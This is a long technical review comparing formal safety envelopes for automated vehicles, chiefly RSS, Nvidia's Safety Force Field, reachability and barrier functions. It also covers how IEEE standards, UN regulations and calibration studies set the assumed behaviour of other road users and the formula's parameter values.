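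Nvidia's model does resemble RSS, and Nvidia's paper even repeats RSS's wording that right of way is "given, not taken". But Mobileye was wrong to count reaction time among the copied features, since Nvidia deliberately leaves it out of the constraints. Nvidia's single overlap test is also a substantive difference, because it permits merges that RSS forbids. Nvidia's paper dates the mathematics behind the model to 2017, the year Mobileye published RSS, although Nvidia announced the model only in 2019. Mobileye's complaint about the safety procedure is fair when applied to the introduction, which explains the braking schedules but doesn't specify the rates.

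### Two methods from control theory

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest possible safety envelope. Let *l(x)* be the distance from state *x* to the nearest failure, negative once the system has failed. A state is safe exactly when V(x) = max over controls of [min over time of *l*] ≥ 0, meaning some way of driving keeps the distance from ever becoming negative. From any state outside this envelope, the car cannot avoid failure. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that the usual computation divides the possible states into a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the practical limit on standard hardware is about six variables. Their example of one car on a small, empty track has five variables and needs about 159 million grid points.

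A control barrier function is a function *h* that is positive inside the envelope and zero at its edge. At every state in the envelope, the car must have some control for which dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is zero at the edge and increases with *h*. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero. At each step, the software chooses the permitted control closest to the planner's, so it usually makes small corrections instead of taking over suddenly. The hard part is finding *h*. Wang and colleagues know of no universal method, and several common ones assume unlimited braking and steering. On their test track, one method classed many states as safe even though the car could no longer stay within its limits from there. Another method avoids this by simulating a known emergency manoeuvre from the current state, much as the Munich checker plans its fail-safe manoeuvre.

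### Proving that the car reaches its goal

Stopping in a live traffic lane satisfies RSS, but a car with a fault may need to reach the hard shoulder. If it brakes for every nearby vehicle, it could obey every RSS rule and never get there. Hasuo's group therefore developed goal-aware RSS, an extension for proving that a manoeuvre achieves its goal as well as being safe.

The extension builds on Floyd-Hoare logic, a standard way of proving that programs are correct. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* writes its statements as [P] α [Q] : S. This means if condition P holds when manoeuvre α begins, the manoeuvre will finish, Q will be true at the end, and S will be true throughout. In ordinary RSS, P is the safety condition, α is the proper response and S is the absence of collisions. The extension adds Q, for example that the car has stopped at a chosen place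 on the shoulder.

*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes a method that splits the journey to the shoulder into stages, such as changing into the next lane, changing again and stopping. The method works backwards from the goal. It finds what must be true before the last stage for that stage to succeed, makes that the goal of the stage before, and continues until it has a condition for starting the whole manoeuvre. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) gives the rule that justifies this. If one manoeuvre leads from A to B and another from B to C, performing them in order leads from A to C.

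### The same cut-in under each method

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 25 m/s, and a car 30 metres ahead in the next lane, travelling at the same speed, starts moving into the ego vehicle's lane. The table compares what each method requires during the lane change.

| Method | Assumption about the merging car | Computing while driving | What the ego vehicle may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
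| RSS | It stops moving across if the gap is unsafe | A formula for each neighbour | Hold its speed, unless it predicts a crash it can avoid |
| Set-based verification | It may make any lawful movement | Under 40 milliseconds per cycle in the BMW | Hold its speed while it has a verified escape |
| Safety Force Field | It carries out its safety procedure or does at least as well | An overlap test for each neighbour | Brake, and swerve away if that helps |
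| Hamilton-Jacobi, worst case | It may do anything physically possible, even try to crash | A look-up, after heavy computation in advance | Anything, until only the best escape remains |
| Control barrier function | Whatever the designer builds into *h* | A small optimisation | Anything close to its plan that keeps the margin from shrinking too fast |
| Goal-aware RSS | The same as RSS, with limits set for the scenario | A formula, after a proof for the scenario | Follow a manoeuvre proved to be safe and to reach its goal |

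RSS and Nvidia's Safety Force Field assign duties differently when a car merges. Under RSS, the merging driver must stop moving sideways. Under the Safety Force Field, both cars must act once their claimed sets overlap. The merging car must steer back, though it may accelerate, and the ego vehicle must brake.

Much of the apparent difference in caution between the methods comes from their settings. With braking limits of 4 and 8 m/s², the RSS example requires 89 metres, Pek and Althoff's formula requires 47, and Nvidia's claimed sets start to overlap at 39. These distances differ entirely because of the assumptions about how long the follower takes to react and whether it might accelerate during that time. Any of these methods would look permissive with an optimistically short reaction time.

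Working at Nvidia, Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues showed in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) that RSS and the Safety Force Field can both be expressed as Hamilton-Jacobi problems. The methods differ in which movements they allow each car and in whether they assume the other car is trying to cause a crash. Under that assumption, driving beside another car can be unsafe because it might swerve at any moment. The same calculation can still allow very short following distances, because it assumes that the ego vehicle makes the best possible response. With instant reactions and equal brakes, two cars at the same speed could drive almost bumper to bumper.

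Leung and colleagues also modelled a motorway merge in which the car already in the lane had less freedom to steer and accelerate, while the merging car had a lower top speed but full control. The unsafe region changed substantially, even though the vehicles and the equation stayed the same. They don't say which safety model is best.

A formula is the better choice for following another vehicle and for simple lane changes, because engineers can verify the small program that evaluates it. Set-based verification is more useful at junctions and around pedestrians, where the possible movements are too varied for a short list of formulas. But it requires a much larger checker, with its own prediction software, trajectory planner and numerical solver. A Hamilton-Jacobi calculation for two cars can fit within the six-variable limit, so engineers can use it offline to measure how much safe driving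 a less compute-intensive rule forbids.

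## Stating what other road users may reasonably be expected to do

Nearly every method above depends on an assumed limit to how badly other people will behave. An envelope's guarantee covers behaviour only up to this limit, called the reasonable worst case. In the RSS following formula, the limit is a single number, B, the hardest braking by the car in front that the rear car must allow for. B can't be derived by proof, so someone has to choose it. Two bodies have worked on the question: a committee of companies at IEEE (an engineers' association that also publishes technical standards) and the United Nations forum where governments agree on vehicle regulations.

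### A list of assumptions without numbers

In April 2022 IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions developers must consider about other road users when they build a safety model. Safety models include formulas such as RSS and the checkers that apply them. In slides from shortly before the standard's final approval, IEEE (2022) defined behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

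For each common driving situation, the committee went through the types of road user and the properties of their movement, such as speed, acceleration and heading. If a change in one property could bring the road user closer to the ego vehicle, the developer must assume a limit for that property. For example, a car in the next lane could approach by accelerating sideways, so the developer must assume a limit on its sideways acceleration. The table lists the main limits.

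| Situation | Limits the developer must assume for others |
| --- | --- |
| Driving behind someone | Hardest braking |
| Driving next to someone | Sideways speed and acceleration, response time |
| Driving between two others | For the one behind: hardest acceleration, weakest braking, response time |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crossing | Speed, rate of turning, response time |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | Hardest acceleration, weakest braking, wandering within the lane |
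| An intersection with everyone in view | Hardest and weakest braking, rate of turning, response time |
| An intersection with hidden road users | Hardest braking, rate of turning, acceleration forwards and sideways |

Developers can't leave out behaviour just because it is illegal. In the crossing situation, the pedestrian may be walking against the signal, and at intersections other drivers may ignore the signals.

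The standard gives all these limits as symbols and doesn't set their values. For example, it requires the developer to assume some maximum braking for the car in front, but the developer chooses the figure. The slides suggest this is because the situations have to suit different speeds and operational design domains (the roads, weather and other conditions a vehicle is designed for), and because people drive differently in different regions. Measurements also vary widely. A companion review of 30 technical documents found maximum pedestrian speeds ranging from 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for someone running across a junction. The higher figure is about 45 km/h, roughly the top speed of an Olympic sprinter, and a car that allowed for it at every kerb would have to drive very slowly through a town.

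Two companies can therefore comply with the standard while assuming very different behaviour. This makes the slides' claim that only IEEE 2846 "provides a framework for acceptable risk" too strong, as the standard sets no pass mark. According to the working group's web page, IEEE's *WG*, the standard also does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and does not guarantee overall safety.

The committee had little existing law to build on, and the slides cite only two precedents. A German rule lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². A UN rule on automated lane keeping classifies any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The UN figure applies to the automated car's own braking, so only the German rule is an assumption about other road users.

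### Choosing and updating the values

IEEE 3321, a recommended practice from April 2025, covers how to choose values for these assumptions. According to IEEE (2025), the developer identifies which assumptions apply in a given scene, finds reasonably foreseeable values for them and updates those values as the scene develops. For instance, the developer might need to set a new limit for a pedestrian who turns from a shop window towards the road. The developer then validates the values by checking the safety model's output against a performance objective. The values therefore depend partly on the objective, and a developer who aims for fewer crashes could validate different values from one who aims for smoother traffic.

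Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users’ Behavior From Realistic Data*, had already tried to take the values directly from traffic. They used almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, covering 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, and set each limit at the largest value they observed. For cyclists travelling next to a car, the maximum sideways speed was zero, based on 73 cases, so a car that relied on this value would assume that cyclists beside it never swerve.

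A longer recording can raise the largest observed value but never lower it. IEEE's definition has a similar weakness. A fleet that drives hundreds of millions of miles will measure behaviour so rare that no human driver plans for it, and all of it would then have a "measurable rate". To exclude any of it, developers need a threshold rate, which the definition doesn't give.

In May 2026 IEEE released an amendment, IEEE 2846a, which adds situations and types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported that the approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer.

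People from self-driving and ride-hailing companies have led the working group since the standard came out. In June 2022, Francesca Favaro of Waymo was acting chair and Kevin Gay of Uber was secretary (IEEE, 2022). IEEE's page for the 2025 document lists Gay as chair. By May 2026, Favaro was interim chair and Chris Becker of the robotaxi company Zoox was secretary. All eight voting members were then companies, namely Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. IEEE notes that regulators occasionally attend as observers. These companies have much of the relevant data, but several would benefit from mild assumptions, which let their cars drive faster and closer to others. The standard doesn't set numerical values for the assumptions, so this conflict of interest matters most when each company chooses its own.

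### A reference driver for regulators

Slides by Ciuffo, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, quote an early UN requirement that automated vehicles must not cause accidents that were "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Whether an accident was foreseeable depends on how other people behave, which is the subject of the IEEE standard. To judge whether the automated car could have prevented it, UN regulators chose a simulated human driver as a reference. If the simulated driver would have avoided a crash, the automated car must avoid it too.

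*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) compares using a reference driver with three other approaches. A regulator could set an overall target, such as a maximum number of deaths, and leave manufacturers to show that their cars meet it. This fits the aims of public policy best, but meeting the target is very difficult to prove. A regulator could also test cars in a fixed list of scenarios and weight the results by how often each scenario occurs. The third option is to prescribe how the car must drive, which risks forcing manufacturers into inferior designs. A reference driver gives manufacturers a clear target that authorities can check fairly easily, but passing the test is little evidence of how many crashes the car will prevent compared with a human.

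UN Regulation 157, which dates from 2021, mostly takes the reference-driver approach. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways, where the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over, and it originally applied only up to 60 km/h. For a slower vehicle that cuts in, the regulation has a short formula. The automated car must avoid a collision if:

TTC > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

Here TTC is the time to collision in seconds, and v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² until the speeds match, and the 0.35 seconds covers the delay before the car brakes that hard. If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the threshold is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The test applies once the other vehicle is 30 centimetres inside the lane, provided its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

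An annex to the regulation contains two more detailed models of a "competent and careful" driver. One has a fixed reaction time. In a cut-in, this driver ignores a vehicle in the next lane until it moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of that lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is under two seconds, and takes a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 7.6 m/s². At 25 m/s, the car covers about 29 metres before it starts to slow. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) point out in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* that the regulation doesn't explain where these values come from. A document from the Japanese car industry gives some background.

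The other is the Fuzzy Safety Model, which Mattas and colleagues designed. It uses fuzzy logic to score a situation between 0 and 1, whereas a conventional rule classes it as either safe or unsafe. The model first checks whether the two vehicles' paths could conflict, and then calculates two scores. The first rises as the car's situation departs from careful, defensive driving, and the second rises above zero when a crash is imminent. While the second score is zero, the model brakes in proportion to the first, up to a comfortable 4 m/s². Once the second score is above zero, the model can brake at up to 6 m/s².

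Braking early reduces the gap needed for hard braking later. A driver closing at 10 m/s who brakes at 7.6 m/s² needs 6.6 metres of gap to lose the speed difference. If the driver has already braked at 4 m/s² for one second, the closing speed is down to 6 m/s, and hard braking then needs only 2.4 metres.

Mattas and colleagues compared four models: the cut-in formula, the reaction-time driver, RSS and their own Fuzzy Safety Model. RSS is a rule for how to drive, so they simulated a driver who obeys it and recorded which scenarios ended in a crash. They then compared all four models with drone recordings of human drivers in ordinary motorway traffic. The first three models can only do nothing or brake hard. Mattas and colleagues argue that this neglects people's ability to drive defensively, and cite an earlier study of 200 cut-ins in Shanghai in which drivers anticipated danger. They found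 that anticipation greatly reduced the number of scenarios that counted as unpreventable, and that the Fuzzy Safety Model classified scenarios best.

Because of this result, a proposal to amend Regulation 157 included the model. But the researchers were testing their own design, and they used recordings of everyday driving, while the regulation uses the models to judge emergencies.

### Replaying 38 near-crashes

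Olleja and colleagues tested both driver models in emergencies. They selected 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving on public roads. In each, a slower car cut in abruptly and the driver behind braked. They reconstructed each event from the video and replaced the real driver's braking with that of one of the models, so the car kept its speed until the model began braking. The car that cut in always followed its original path.

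| Result in 38 events | Reaction-time driver | Fuzzy Safety Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Braked earlier than the real driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the real driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

If nobody had braked, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The reaction-time driver failed to prevent 3 of those crashes, and in all three the other car was moving sideways quickly. The model reacts after the same delay however fast the other car moves, but Olleja and colleagues point out that urgency affects how soon people react in rear-end conflicts. The real driver braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane in 63 percent of the events. The reaction-time driver did so in 35 percent of the events in which it braked.

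The Fuzzy Safety Model braked more than two seconds before the real driver in five events, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. Small sideways movements by other vehicles seem to trigger it. In their own test, Mattas and colleagues had also found that it often reacted to vehicles that never crossed the lane marking.

The real drivers' record is perfect partly because the sample excluded crashes. But only 3 of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes, so excluding them explains little of the gap. The sample also excluded drivers who swerved and drivers whose distraction contributed to the event. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed American drivers, and younger drivers tend to notice hazards more slowly. Olleja and colleagues therefore think their sample represents average or slightly worse drivers. If so, a competent driver should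 brake earlier than these drivers did, which makes the reaction-time driver look worse and the Fuzzy Safety Model somewhat better.

The two errors have different consequences. An authority that uses the reaction-time driver as its benchmark could approve a car that crashes where ordinary people wouldn't. An authority that uses the Fuzzy Safety Model could class a crash as preventable because the model had already slowed for a wobble that a careful person would ignore. Olleja and colleagues object to both models because neither matches the driver it is meant to represent. The reaction-time driver's error is more serious for road safety, although 38 cut-ins are too few to show how either model performs in other emergencies.

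### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the UN forum adopted rules for automated driving in general. For years before that, Regulation 157 had covered only lane keeping. The new rules apply to any system that can do all the driving in the conditions it was designed for, even if a person sometimes has to take over. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* identifies the rules as two parallel texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26.

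The two texts share their technical content but differ in legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, likely including the European Union, Japan and South Korea, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides separately whether to adopt it. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety regulator, a country that finds it can't adopt the text must notify the UN forum in writing and explain why.

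Both texts rely on a safety case rather than a fixed set of tests. The manufacturer must submit this structured argument, made up of claims, reasons and evidence, for review by an authority or a designated assessor. It must also have an audited safety management system and monitor its cars after they go on sale. In March 2026 Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Bennett Jones adds that the driving system can't rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time, so training must stop before a learned policy is used to drive.

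The required level of safety is at least that of a competent and careful human driver, which the regulation describes as a "general concept". Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply this concept. They could use a reference driver, a list of behaviours or both, and the guidance does not presume that any of these approaches is better. A British proposal of 31 May 2026 contained the same idea.

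This lets manufacturers largely define the reasonable worst case, subject to the reviewer's agreement. It avoids making flawed driver models compulsory, and manufacturers can use better ones as researchers develop them. But cars are harder to compare if each manufacturer uses its own definition, and a weak definition may be visible only to the authority that reviews it. With the published models in Regulation 157, anyone can run them and see which crashes count as preventable.

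Some national authorities are making the concept more specific. The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that the Dutch approval authority is considering a definition based on drivers good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Britain proposes ten behavioural principles, such as anticipating hazards and driving predictably. It rejected a numerical target because too few self-driving cars are on British roads to show whether they meet one. China's representative told a UN working party in January that China is preparing its own regulation, with more detailed provisions than the UN text (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reproduces the session report).

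### What "reasonable" should mean

These choices reflect a dispute about whether "reasonable" means what people do, what the law requires or what a driver could prevent. IEEE's definition is closest to observed behaviour. Pek and Althoff's set-based method starts from the law, and the UN uses reference drivers to determine what is preventable.

Planning for what people actually do is safer, because some drivers run red lights and some pedestrians cross against the signal. A car that plans only for lawful behaviour can hit them without being at fault. However, legislatures have the authority to make law, and it doesn't change whenever someone collects more data. But traffic law rarely includes the numbers that an envelope needs. It usually prohibits dangerous driving without specifying how hard the car in front might brake, though the German limit of 10 m/s² is an exception.

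Observed behaviour is less suitable as a standard for the automated car's own driving. Olleja (2026) concludes in the doctoral thesis *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* that it is a problematic basis for safety targets when used alone. Olleja also finds that drivers adapt only modestly to the crash risk a short following gap creates when they look away from the road. A car that copied human following distances would copy this weakness too. The British draft tries to avoid the problem by accepting human driving data only if it represents drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This combines observation with legal criteria, and somebody still has to decide which drivers meet them.

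Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for two decisions. Observed behaviour is the better guide to what other people will do, provided that someone states how rare an action must be before the car may ignore it. The law is more useful for deciding who was at fault. Preventability is a sensible standard for the automated car's own duty because nobody can require a car to do the impossible, but what counts as preventable depends on whose abilities are used to judge it.

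Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, consulted on three standards for automated vehicles: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The government later proposed the competent and careful driver standard, which 56 percent of respondents supported and 39 percent opposed. Some critics wanted a more ambitious standard because computers don't get tired or distracted.

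The British government rejected a higher standard partly because, according to industry respondents, nobody has defined one that can be measured. Regulation 157 comes close to defining one, at least for cut-ins. Its formula allows an automated system 0.35 seconds to perceive the danger and reach the required braking, while the driver in its reaction-time model needs 1.15 seconds to start braking. The two times are measured from different points in the cut-in, so the formula isn't stricter in every case, but it sets a measurable duty based on what a machine can do.

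## Setting the numbers in the formula

The RSS following distance depends heavily on the limits chosen for response time, acceleration and braking. For two cars at 25 m/s, published sets of values give distances from about 5 to 101 metres. IEEE 2846 leaves the choice of values to developers.

### Intel's starting values

Intel, which bought Mobileye in 2017, released an open-source library that evaluates the RSS formulas. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* explains how the developers chose the library's default values. It describes them as suggestions, open to discussion and regulation, and users can change them without editing the code. The worked example of 89 metres used the default values for following another car.

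| Quantity | Starting value | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response time of the ego vehicle | 1 s | Faster than a person, to avoid being too restrictive |
| Response time of everyone else | 2 s | Common-sense figure for human drivers |
| Hardest acceleration | 3.5 m/s² | Near the bottom of the range for ordinary cars at low speed (3.4 to 7 m/s²) |
| Least braking after the response time | 4 m/s² | German driving-school rule of thumb |
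| Least braking when another car approaches in the ego vehicle's lane | 3 m/s² | The car on the wrong side should brake harder |
| Hardest braking | 8 m/s² | German driving-school rule of thumb |
| Hardest sideways acceleration | 0.2 m/s² | Cars must be able to pass each other in narrow lanes |
| Least sideways braking | 0.8 m/s² | The same |
| Sideways margin, μ | 10 cm | Covers small wobbles |

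The ego vehicle can't reliably detect whether a computer or a person is driving another car, so the library treats the other driver as human. This matters most when the ego vehicle moves in front of another car. If the driver behind takes 2 seconds to respond, the formula requires a gap of about 146 metres at 25 m/s, which is rarely available in busy traffic.

Intel is least sure about braking. Modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², and Intel doubts that anyone could, or should, forbid drivers from braking that hard. It thinks a legal limit on acceleration is more likely.

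The library also applies the same acceleration limit to every vehicle, even though the ego vehicle's software can check whether acceleration is planned. Intel argues that a car can speed up when no acceleration is planned, for instance downhill, and that if the formula became law, the required distance would apply whatever the plan. The slope argument is a weak defence of 3.5 m/s², since a 5 percent slope accelerates a car by only about 0.5 m/s². The legal argument is better, because an outside observer can measure the distance but can't see the plan.

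### What each number costs

The table changes one value at a time and leaves the others at Intel's starting values. Both cars are travelling at 25 m/s.

| Change | Safe distance | Time to cover it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89 m | 3.6 s |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 63 m | 2.5 s |
| Response time of 2 s | 146 m | 5.8 s |
| No acceleration during the response time | 64 m | 2.6 s |
| Rear car brakes at 3 m/s² | 123 m | 4.9 s |
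| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 55 m | 2.2 s |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 97 m | 3.9 s |
| Front car brakes at 12 m/s² | 102 m | 4.1 s |
| Front car stops instantly | 128 m | 5.1 s |

Arguments about RSS focus mostly on how hard the front car can brake, but this is one of the numbers that add less following distance when set cautiously. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, defends milder assumptions on Intel's behalf. Weast argues that to guarantee it would never hit the car ahead, a car would have to assume that every car could brake like a race car, which would lead to "extremely long following distances" that worsen traffic and annoy other drivers. The worked example only partly supports this argument. Raising the front car's assumed braking from 8 to 12 m/s² adds 13 metres, and even the most extreme value can add no more than 39 metres, the front car's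 stopping distance at 8 m/s². The proportional increase is larger for a car with a fast response and strong brakes, since its safe distance is shorter to begin with.

The rear car's braking has a much larger effect. Engineers can set b, the rear car's minimum braking, well below what its brakes can do. A car that keeps the 89-metre gap and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs only 38 metres. The rest is a reserve for a wet road or for a front car that brakes harder than expected. Raising b to 6 m/s² shortens the gap by 34 metres but uses up part of that reserve. Intel also warns against setting b higher than people normally brake.

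The acceleration assumed during the response time adds proportionally more to the safe distance in town. Intel calculates that at 50 km/h, with a 2-second response, assuming an acceleration of 4 m/s² doubles the safe distance from 40 metres to 80. German drivers customarily keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which would be 25 metres at that speed. Intel therefore suggests assuming that a car accelerates only up to the speed limit, which removes the acceleration term for a car already at the limit.

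### Sideways limits in narrow lanes

Lane width largely determines the numbers for sideways movement. Intel considers two lanes, each 3 metres wide, with a 2-metre-wide car in the middle of each, so each car is half a metre from the line between them. The furthest a driver with a 2-second response could drift under the RSS sideways rule has to fit into that half metre. Otherwise, two cars driving normally side by side would already be too close.

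If the limits for sideways acceleration and sideways braking are equal, Intel finds that they must be below 0.1 m/s². It says a lane change would then take almost 8 seconds, though that is the time needed to move 1.5 metres, and crossing a full 3-metre lane would take about 11. Intel therefore assumes stronger braking than acceleration. With limits of 0.2 m/s² for acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for braking, the drifting car moves 40 centimetres during the response time and another 10 while braking, which uses up the half metre exactly. The 10-centimetre margin fits only because the ego vehicle responds in 1 second and so needs less room than its neighbour.

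Real drivers can easily exceed 0.2 m/s². A driver who moves 3 metres sideways in four seconds, accelerating for the first half and decelerating for the second, reaches 0.75 m/s². If the ego vehicle allowed for that with a 2-second response, it would need about 3 metres for the neighbour's drift alone and could never drive beside anyone. The value of 0.2 is therefore the most that narrow lanes allow, and is a poor measure of how badly people drive.

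### Measuring the response time

At 25 m/s, each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 5 metres to the safe distance. Engineers can measure the response time on their own system, which makes it easier to justify than the other numbers in the formula.

Dehler and colleagues studied cars that hand trajectory planning to a remote server. They made a dummy object appear in front of a simulated car and timed the car's reaction. After 500 runs, they set the response time to the 99th percentile of the measurements, which was 0.319 seconds with onboard planning and 0.450 seconds with the remote server. With Intel's other starting values, these response times give safe distances of about 54 and 61 metres at 25 m/s, so remote planning adds about 7 metres to the safe distance.

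Those times leave out the sensors and object detection, which the simulation replaced. For eight drives on public roads, the researchers used 0.789 and 0.87 seconds, which include the missing steps and an extra 0.3 seconds to make critical situations easier to create. On seven occasions the car prepared to return to onboard planning but did not have to switch because the gap recovered. On six others the preparation made the switch faster, and on another four the situation became dangerous too suddenly for the car to prepare.

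A 99 percent value also means that a system running ten times a second exceeds its assumed response time about once every ten seconds. Dehler and colleagues consider this acceptable because the next cycle comes 0.1 seconds later and will very probably be on time. Their argument relies on slow cycles occurring at random, but they also note that dense traffic increases delays, so slow cycles may cluster where gaps are shortest. Adding one cycle to the response time would cover a single late cycle and increase the required gap by about 5 metres.

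An average reaction time is harder to defend, because the cars must often take longer than that, and the proof doesn't apply when they do. Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024), in *eRSS-RAMP*, use 0.83 seconds, the average in data from Californian trials of automated vehicles. They add half a millisecond for messages between cars, which makes a difference of less than 3 centimetres at 25 m/s.

### Fitting the formula to recorded traffic

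For the remaining numbers, several groups have used recordings of human drivers. In 2021 Naumann and colleagues chose RSS values using highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. *A Parameter Analysis on RSS in Overtaking Situations on German Highways* (Königshof, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) extended this work to overtaking. According to Lin and colleagues, the aim was to find values that allow thorough safety checks without impeding traffic. The researchers were therefore looking for an acceptable compromise between safety and traffic flow, rather than values that cover the worst behaviour on the road.

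Developers can also take individual limits from the same recordings. In *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023) took maximum braking rates from highD of 4.4 m/s² for cars and 3.2 m/s² for lorries. If a developer used 4.4 m/s² as the front car's hardest braking, the safe distance in the worked example would fall from 89 metres to 57. But the recordings mostly show ordinary driving, and a car that never braked harder than 4.4 m/s² in them may well be capable of 8 m/s² or more.

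Huang, Elli and colleagues (2021), in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, fitted the values jointly, using recordings from Los Angeles. They treated this as an optimisation problem and cross-checked safe driving against safety-critical driving, so they didn't need many recordings of collisions. Singh and colleagues, who worked on assignment to NHTSA, list the results of two of Huang and colleagues' methods and use a third set of values alongside them.

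*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) instead sets the rear car's braking so that the formula roughly reproduces a German rule of thumb: the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h, or 50 metres at 100 km/h. The table compares the resulting distances for two cars at 25 m/s.

| Values | ρ | a | b | B | Safe distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
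| Intel, starting values | 1 s | 3.5 | 4 | 8 | 89 m |
| Huang and colleagues, method 1 | 1.924 s | 3.805 | 4.585 | 4.585 | 101 m |
| Huang and colleagues, method 2 | 0.117 s | 4.836 | 7.986 | 8.086 | 5 m |
| Singh and colleagues, third set | 0.75 s | 3.805 | 6 | 7 | 40 m |
| *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* | 0.6 s | 5 | 6 | 8 | 42 m |

Huang and colleagues' two methods give distances that differ by a factor of about 20. Fitting the formula is hard partly because four numbers determine one distance, so we can't tell from a recorded gap whether the driver reacts slowly or brakes gently. But that can't explain why the distances are so far apart, so the fitting method seems to matter more than the traffic. The second method's response time of 0.117 seconds is implausibly short for a person, and shorter than the onboard computing time that Dehler and colleagues measured.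 The first method's response time is long, which made it class far too many moments as unsafe when Singh and colleagues applied it to highD.

Even a moderate distance conflicts with how people drive. With the values based on the German rule, *Temporal Logic* found 99,656 pairs of cars in highD that were too close at some point. In 32,398 of these pairs, the cars had been safely apart for at least 0.6 seconds before the gap became too short. In 28,881 of those, the gap also stayed too short for at least 0.6 seconds, so most of these violations were more than momentary.

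### Adjusting the numbers to the road

Recordings of dry motorways can't supply braking values for snow. If grip and both braking limits fall by half, the safe distance in the worked example rises from 89 metres to about 152. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) identifies this range of conditions as a central difficulty for RSS, because values that are safe on ice make a car very slow on dry asphalt. Calibration doesn't remove this difficulty. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes from three earlier studies that values matching average human behaviour may be too lax in bad conditions and too strict in good ones.

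Their own system adjusts the values while the car is driving. Every two seconds, a vision-language model (a neural network that takes in images and outputs text) labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting from the front camera's image. Software converts these labels into an estimate of tyre grip and a score for visibility. When grip is lower, the envelope permits less combined braking and steering, because both depend on the same tyres. Poor visibility lengthens the following distance. In simulation, the system completed every trial and outperformed both a conventional controller and another controller guided by a vision-language model.

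The drawback is that a learned component now sets the limits. If the model misclassifies snow as a wet road, the checker will use the wrong grip value in an otherwise correct formula. The model's only labels are dry, wet and snow, so it has none for black ice, which is also hard to see in a camera image. It would be safer to let the model tighten the limits but never relax them beyond a fixed set that engineers had verified for the worst permitted road surface, though this would give up most of the gain on dry roads.

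*SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how traffic will move, adapts the values to other vehicles by inferring their acceleration and braking limits from their recent trajectories. This is reasonable for prediction, but it would be a poor way to set a safety limit, because a driver who has braked gently so far may still make an emergency stop.

### Can fitted values be a worst case?

Whether fitted numbers give a reasonable worst case depends on what the researchers fitted. If they measured how hard cars brake in emergencies, the upper end of those measurements is evidence for B. A developer could choose a limit that very few cars exceed and state how often they do. That limit would still be a reasonable worst case, with a known rate of exceptions.

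Values fitted to following distances can't serve as a worst case. They reproduce how close people drive, which is often closer than would be safe if the car in front braked hard. Weast acknowledges this and treats it as an ordinary risk of using the roads. That may be a good reason to accept a shorter distance, but the fitted numbers then describe a risk that society tolerates, and calling them a worst case overstates what the proof shows.

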